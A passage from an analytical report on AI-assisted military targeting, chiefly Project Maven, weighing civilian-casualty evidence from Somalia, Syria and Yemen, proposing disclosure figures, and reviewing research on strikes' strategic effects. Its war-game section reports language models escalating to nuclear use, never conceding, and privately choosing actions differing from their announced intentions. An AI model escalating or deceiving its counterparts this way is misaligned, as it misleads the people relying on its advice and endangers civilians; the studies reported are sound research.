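Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Had each strike remained as deadly as before, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, accounting for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but the evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak. Based on the shares in the table, about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

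The rules for strikes changed in the same period. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

The timing suggests that the rules affected the number of strikes more than the software did. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. It also quotes a statement from early 2019 that strikes had tripled since 2016, which implies about 16 in that year. If so, strikes roughly doubled in 2017, almost entirely before Maven arrived, and rose by about a third in 2018. Maven may well have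 contributed to the 2018 rise, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

The sources also disagree on the basic counts. For 2017, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* reports 0 to 15 civilians killed in 35 air and drone strikes. Africa Command disputed many allegations and said that the armed group al-Shabaab used doctored footage and coerced residents into making false claims. But experts cited by The Intercept warned that the military might count more dead civilians as combatants under the relaxed standards. Airwars's totals are higher than the official ones because they include alleged strikes that the United States has not acknowledged.

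Early Maven models were poor enough to cause mistakes. According to Manson's book on the project, their detection accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10 percent. But the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have done better there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, which is worrying because people were first learning to check the models' output there.

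In April 2018 an American task force, operating under the loosened rules that the Pulitzer Center (2023) describes, killed a woman and a child in a strike after mistaking them for an adult man. Maven had been in the country for about four months, but no public evidence shows whether anyone used it for that strike.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That is fair, but the same figures cannot show that it increased harm. For example, if the looser rules alone would have led to 100 deaths, Maven could have prevented 21 of them and the toll would still have risen from 25 to 79. Shabibi acknowledges other causes and says the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions almost impossible.

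### The vehicle at Barisha

The clearest public case of a harmful strike after a Maven detection occurred in Syria in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

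A survivor named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm, and his left hand is partly disabled. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

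If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. The mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, which Maven's label could not establish. The commander had to make that judgment in the middle of a raid. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters on their way to help al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved American lives.

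Better detection may also increase harm when the assessment that follows is weak. In Barisha, Barakat and his friends would probably have got home if nobody had noticed their vehicle.

### Yemen in 2024 and 2025

The United States bombed Yemen's Houthi movement in two campaigns, both in response to attacks on shipping. The first, with Britain, ran from January 2024 to January 2025 under President Biden. The second ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025 under President Trump and was much deadlier. The arrival of AI can't explain the difference, because US Central Command was already using Maven during the first campaign. In Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an official named Moore describes using computer vision to find possible threats and calls Maven "exceptionally critical to our function".

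Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in the 2025 campaign, and at least 258 in all American attacks on Yemen from 2002 until that campaign began, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025). The earlier total includes two decades of strikes on al-Qaeda as well as the Biden campaign, for which Airwars does not appear to have published a separate total. The Yemen Data Project, another monitor, counted 21 civilians killed in the Biden campaign and 238 in the 2025 campaign.

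How much civilian deaths per strike rose depends on the number of American strikes in the first campaign, which is disputed. The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 strikes in 2025 and says this was more than in the entire first campaign. On those figures, the average strike killed up to 11 times as many civilians as before. The Houthi leader claimed there were more than 930 strikes in 2024, according to AP's *New US airstrike campaign targeting Yemen’s Houthi rebels more intense than last* (2025). If he was right, the rise was about 31-fold. The two sources may be counting different things, such as whole attacks and single bombs.

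Two strikes caused about two-thirds of the deaths that Airwars recorded in 2025. An attack on the Ras Isa fuel port on 17 April killed at least 84 civilians. Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* lists 68 detainees killed on 28 April at a detention centre in Saada, where most of the people held were African migrants. The remaining 72 deaths are still more than three times the Yemen Data Project's total for the first campaign.

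Reviewers would have needed to check different things in each case. Central Command said it attacked the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue, so it had not misidentified the target. Confirming the target's identity would not have saved anyone, but examining proportionality more closely, or when the fewest people would be there, might have. At the detention centre, a recent image or a question to an aid organisation might have shown who was inside, if the planners did not already know.

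The Pentagon has since accepted a large part of this toll. A review sent to Congress found that three strikes in April 2025, including the one on the port, killed 153 civilians and injured 243, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). Airwars' running tally, which does not include that review, lists only 13 deaths in Yemen that the United States had confirmed. The official figures available in 2025 greatly understated the campaign's harm to civilians.

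Several things besides AI changed between the campaigns. The 2025 strikes aimed to eliminate the Houthi leadership and organisation, according to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*, from a Swedish university's conflict database. Leaders tend to live and meet among other people. In the first week, more than 55 percent of strikes hit non-military targets, compared with 16 percent in the first campaign, as Common Dreams' *Deadliest Week of Bombing Since January 2022 in Renewed US Strikes* (2025) reports from the Yemen Data Project's figures. (One week is a small sample, and the classification is the monitor's own.)

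The pace was also much higher, at more than six strikes a day. Wes Bryant, who used to head civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon, told Airwars that protecting civilians to the standard of earlier campaigns was nearly impossible at that intensity, in crowded cities, with no partner forces and few intelligence sources on the ground. The Guardian reports that Airwars takes the higher death rate as a sign that American policy had changed. That is probably right, but Airwars inferred it from the results, and no published order shows what level of harm commanders could accept in either campaign.

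### The case that AI protects civilians

Manson says in an interview republished by techyes that many of the operators who worked on Maven hoped it would save American lives and reduce civilian harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, an advocate named Burgos-Herrera argues that AI tools give a trained targeting officer better data but leave the decision to a person. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm.

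The argument is strongest for tasks that people do badly because there is too much to watch. In a 2022 report for the American research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski proposed software that would warn a crew when civilians walk into the area, when the scene no longer matches the collateral damage estimate, or when a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. Such an alert gives the operator a reason to stop. A false alarm causes a delay, which for most buildings matters much less than wrongly identifying one as a target.

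But this argument applies largely to software that looks for reasons to hold fire. Such software could reduce harm even if people trusted it too much, provided they did not treat the absence of a warning as proof that the area was clear. Software that proposes targets reduces harm only if its proposals are better than those people would have made, or if it frees time that staff then spend on checking, though commanders can just as easily use that time for more strikes.

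None of these advocates appears to have published a count of civilians spared. The Pentagon has tested how often Maven identifies objects correctly, but Barisha illustrates why those tests can't replace such a count. A convincing figure would come from comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, under the same rules and against similar targets. The claim that AI reduces harm is therefore plausible but untested, and so is the claim that it increases harm when the rules stay the same.

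### What armies would have to publish

It is often impossible to establish even whether AI played a part in a strike. An American strike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, when Central Command was openly discussing its use of computer vision. A spokesperson told Airwars and *The Independent* that there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting. That may be true, but outsiders have no record to check it against. Dorsey argues in Newswav that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

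To isolate the effect of review, an army would need to release at least the following totals for each campaign.

| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Recommendations made, and strikes based on them | Shows how much of the campaign the software influenced |
| Recommendations rejected, with the reason | Separates doubts about identity from concern about civilian harm |
| Recommendations changed | Captures a smaller bomb or a later hour, which a count of rejections misses |
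| Time spent on each | Shows whether longer checks catch more errors |
| Errors confirmed later, among both approved and rejected targets | Allows an estimate of how many errors operators catch |
| Civilian deaths per strike, and the limit in force | Separates accepted harm from mistakes |

No army has released enough data to calculate how often its operators catch wrong recommendations, even for a single week, but a hypothetical example shows the method. Suppose operators receive 10,000 recommendations, approve 9,600 and reject 400. Independent analysts then examine a random sample of each group, using only evidence from before the decision, and find that 2 percent of the approved targets and 60 percent of the rejected ones were wrong. The operators therefore missed about 192 wrong targets and caught about 240, or 56 percent of the total. They also rejected about 160 valid targets.

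A catch rate would still not show which part of the review caught the errors. To find out, an army could randomly give some deliberate targets an extra hour of checking and compare the results. If the extra hour cut the share of wrong targets among those approved from 2 percent to 1 percent, about 2,300 approved targets in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. That is a lot, but *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the number of American strikes on Iran at 13,500, almost all supported by Maven.

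Campaign totals released a year later seem unlikely to help an enemy, although armies will object that they would. Details of a particular sensor or target might help, and parliamentary committees or outside auditors with security clearance could examine whatever is not published.

At least one command is disclosing less. In spring 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty assessments with reporters while the new administration settled its policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). The command carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, nearly twice the previous record. The Pentagon has also cut most of the civilian-harm staff who could have compiled casualty figures.

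## Evidence on the strategic consequences of strikes

A strike can lead its victims' neighbours to join the enemy, or bring another country into the war. A protocol that requires operators to weigh such effects depends on their ability to foresee them. Most of the evidence comes from wars against insurgents, where killing civilians has usually increased violence on average, but that average is a poor guide to the effect of any one strike.

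### Civilian deaths and later attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), tracked violence in Iraq's 104 districts week by week from 2004 to early 2009. They used the US-led Coalition's reports of about 169,000 insurgent attacks and counts of civilian deaths from the non-profit group Iraq Body Count. Units that fight harder may both kill more civilians and face more attacks, so the researchers compared districts with similar recent histories of violence. They argue that after this adjustment, whether a stray bullet hits someone is largely a matter of chance.

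For each civilian whom Coalition forces killed, insurgents made about 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The typical incident killed two civilians, which meant about 0.9 extra attacks in an average district of 277,000 people. The effect faded within two to five weeks. Attacks seemed to fall after insurgents killed civilians, but the evidence for this is weaker.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. A regression in the same paper gives an estimate about 60 times smaller, perhaps because a few incidents with many deaths distort that estimate. The regression explains only about 0.2 percent of the weekly changes in attacks. Knowing how many civilians had died would therefore have barely helped an officer predict the next week's violence in a particular district.

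The increase came from the more urban half of the districts. In the regression, the effect was clear only in districts with a mix of ethnic and religious groups, while in the matched comparison it was largest in Sunni districts.

Condra and Shapiro argue that people angry about civilian deaths tell soldiers less about where insurgents are. Shaver and Shapiro (2021) later supported this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, using declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them.

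In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) used military records from January 2009 to March 2010 to study violence in Afghanistan. They estimated that a typical incident, in which the NATO-led force killed or wounded two civilians, led to six more violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks. They later revised that estimate from six incidents to one. PRI (2013) reported the original figure and the argument that sparing civilians also protects troops.

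The Afghan effect was slower than the Iraqi one and strongest close to where the harm had occurred. Condra and colleagues took this as a sign of revenge, and they found no comparable long-term effect in Iraq. If they are right, the same mistake mainly deprived the Coalition of informants in Iraq but created new fighters in Afghanistan. The contrast may be less sharp, because Wright, Condra and colleagues found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that Afghans, too, gave security forces intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians.

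An operator could apply the Iraqi estimate to the warehouse strike, with its three expected deaths, and predict 1.3 extra attacks. That prediction would be of very little use if the warehouse belonged to a regular army in a country with no insurgency. Even in Iraq, the estimate would have been more useful to staff planning hundreds of strikes and setting a limit on civilian deaths for all of them than to an operator judging one strike.

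### The algorithm that scored Vietnamese hamlets

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) studies an early case in which a computer influenced where bombs fell. From 1970 to 1972, the American military used an algorithm to rate the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. American advisers and local officials collected answers to 169 questions on security, politics and the economy.

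The algorithm divided most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it first treated five classes for the hamlet, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely, then updated their probabilities with every answer using Bayes's rule. It converted the probabilities into an average score, with five points for A and one for E, and rounded it to a whole number. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade, which went to military planners.

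Rounding could give almost identical hamlets different grades. For example, probabilities of 55 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 5 percent for C give a score of 4.50, which rounds up to an A. Probabilities of 54, 41 and 5 percent give a score of 4.49, which rounds down to a B.

Planners considered a hamlet's grade when they allocated air strikes, and a lower grade made bombing more likely. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores behind the grades from documents and surviving computer tapes. They could then compare hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it, almost as if the bombing had been assigned at random.

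A score just below a threshold raised the share of months in the next quarter with strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28 percent. Hamlets just above and just below the thresholds had been similar beforehand. In 1969, when the military calculated the scores but did not yet distribute them, the thresholds made no difference to bombing. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the scores affected where ground troops went.

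The table shows the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount. The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation was active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collected taxes | −25 |
| Residents had access to a primary school | −16 |
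| Households took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent range for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the result for attacks is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But most of the outcomes point in the same direction, opposite to what the bombing was supposed to achieve.

Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made more bombing likely. Software that ranks areas by recent violence could create the same feedback loop today, and an operator who saw only the latest ranking could not detect it.

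The findings apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginal grade. Planners would have bombed a known headquarters anyway, so such targets do not affect the estimates. Dell and Querubin say their results are most relevant when an air war speeds up and intelligence does not keep pace. This happened in Vietnam. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before allocating a sortie, but the military cut down the procedure as the number of sorties grew. South Vietnamese officials were supposed to approve attacks on villages thought to be helping the Viet Cong, but they often gave blanket permission instead.

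Dell and Querubin cite contrary evidence from Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks fell in Chechen villages after Russian forces shelled them. Indiscriminate shelling is unlawful whether or not it reduces attacks, but the finding means that an officer can't assume civilian harm always increases violence.

An army whose software uses a cut-off could repeat the Vietnam analysis on its own strikes if it kept the exact scores. Months later, analysts could compare areas that scored just above and just below the cut-off. They would learn far more about strategic effects this way than by asking operators to predict them.

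### The 2009 restrictions in Afghanistan

Commanders can act on an average effect without predicting the result of each strike. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ordered his officers to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. Troops could still call for air support in self-defence if they had no other option. Condra and colleagues quote him telling the Senate in June that the force should minimise civilian casualties "even when doing so makes our task more difficult".

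Civilian deaths from air strikes fell from 552 in 2008 to 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, according to the United Nations mission in Afghanistan. The fighting intensified over those years, so the restrictions very probably saved lives. It is much harder to tell whether they weakened the insurgency. Total civilian deaths kept rising because insurgents killed more people, and a large increase in American troops changed the war at the same time.

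Many soldiers objected that the rules put them in danger. Critics most often cited an ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009, when officers at a command post refused or delayed artillery and air support. Five Americans and several Afghan soldiers died as a result of the battle. A military investigation blamed negligent leadership at the command post. The rules allowed support in such a case, but officers who fear breaking a rule may apply it more strictly than its author intended. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, seems to have seen this risk, because he barred subordinates from adding restrictions without his approval.

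Coalition deaths in Afghanistan rose from 521 in 2009 to 711 in 2010, but the coalition also had many more troops there, and they were moving into areas the Taliban had controlled. The totals therefore can't show whether efforts to protect civilians put troops at greater risk. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, has argued that the coalition reduced those casualties without increasing the risk to its own troops.

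The revised Afghan estimate weakens the argument that restraint makes troops safer. Suppose that withholding ten air strikes prevents two incidents that harm civilians. This would avert 12 later clashes on the original estimate, which could easily outweigh the added danger in ten battles, but only two on the revised estimate. The legal and moral reasons for sparing civilians would be the same in either case, but a commander who promised his troops that restraint would make them safer might be wrong.

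### Escalation in war games

Studies of insurgencies provide little evidence about how a rival government would respond to a strike. Real crises between nuclear powers are too rare for statistical analysis, so researchers use war games, and in several recent games they have tested how language models behave.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts (214 in a later version) in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the result as models being significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Human vs. Machine* itself makes a less sweeping claim, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. This sensitivity to the scenario may be the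 bigger problem for anyone who relies on the models' advice.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

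GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random accident built into the game made its chosen action more extreme.

The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. Each model also played only a few games, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the result somewhat supports Kwik's worry that urgent requests could change a model's advice.

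The way people set up a model also affects how much it escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the design of an earlier war game, in which all five models tested had escalated, and found that two simple changes by the user substantially reduced escalation. This helps armies that want cautious advice, but it also means that a model's apparent restraint could depend on instructions that an operator never sees and that someone else could change.

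A model's choices in a game do not forecast what a real government would do. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such games provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour that drives conflict. An officer who asked a model how Beijing would react to a strike could get a fluent answer with no record of accuracy to support it.

Nobody appears to have given experienced players a mixture of good and bad AI advice and counted how often they followed each kind. That experiment would be difficult to design because crisis games often have no agreed right answer. Some recent games involve experienced players but address other questions. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, an AI system played Russia against a NATO team in an Arctic conflict. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players with at least ten years in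 national security managed a crisis with differing knowledge of a rival's AI.

### Who should answer strategic questions

Operators can still report facts that suggest a strike might provoke another government, such as the presence of foreign staff at the clinic beside the warehouse, but they need accurate records. NATO's databases listed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its old address in 1999, and an outdated record contributed to the attack on the school in Minab.

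Most questions about how another government would respond to a strike need an answer before the recommendation arrives. Armies therefore use restricted target lists, which name lawful targets that units may not strike, or may strike only in certain ways, without further approval. For example, if the missile launcher at the edge of the village is a type that can also carry nuclear warheads, the enemy might see its destruction as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. An operator can identify the type, but the government has to decide beforehand whether it is off limits.

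| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Would the weapon's effects cross a border? | Operator, from the map and the hazard area |
| Are a third country's personnel at the site? | Operator, with the date of the last check |
| Is it a shrine, a monument or a leader's home? | Operator, using a list that regional specialists keep up to date |
| Could this type of launcher carry nuclear weapons? | Operator identifies the type; the government decides in advance whether units may strike it |
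| How much civilian harm is acceptable in this district? | Senior commander, who revises the limit as evidence on later violence comes in |
| Might this strike bring another country into the war? | Political leaders, in advance where possible |

Referring cases to senior officials works only if there are few of them. If 2 percent of 1,000 daily recommendations needed a minister's decision, the minister would face 20 a day and might soon approve them with little scrutiny. Sensitive-target rules, like those in the warehouse case, are best kept for cases that the lists did not anticipate.

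Operators also cannot see the risk that builds up across many strikes. If each of 1,000 strikes has an independent one in a thousand chance of provoking a much wider war, an operator would reasonably call the risk of any one strike negligible, but the chance that at least one provokes such a war is 63 percent. The combined pattern of strikes can also be dangerous. Forty operators might each approve a routine-looking strike on one coastal radar, while the enemy loses radar coverage of its whole coast and concludes that an invasion is coming. Someone with authority to remove targets therefore has to review the whole list, and review it again whenever the software adds a large batch.
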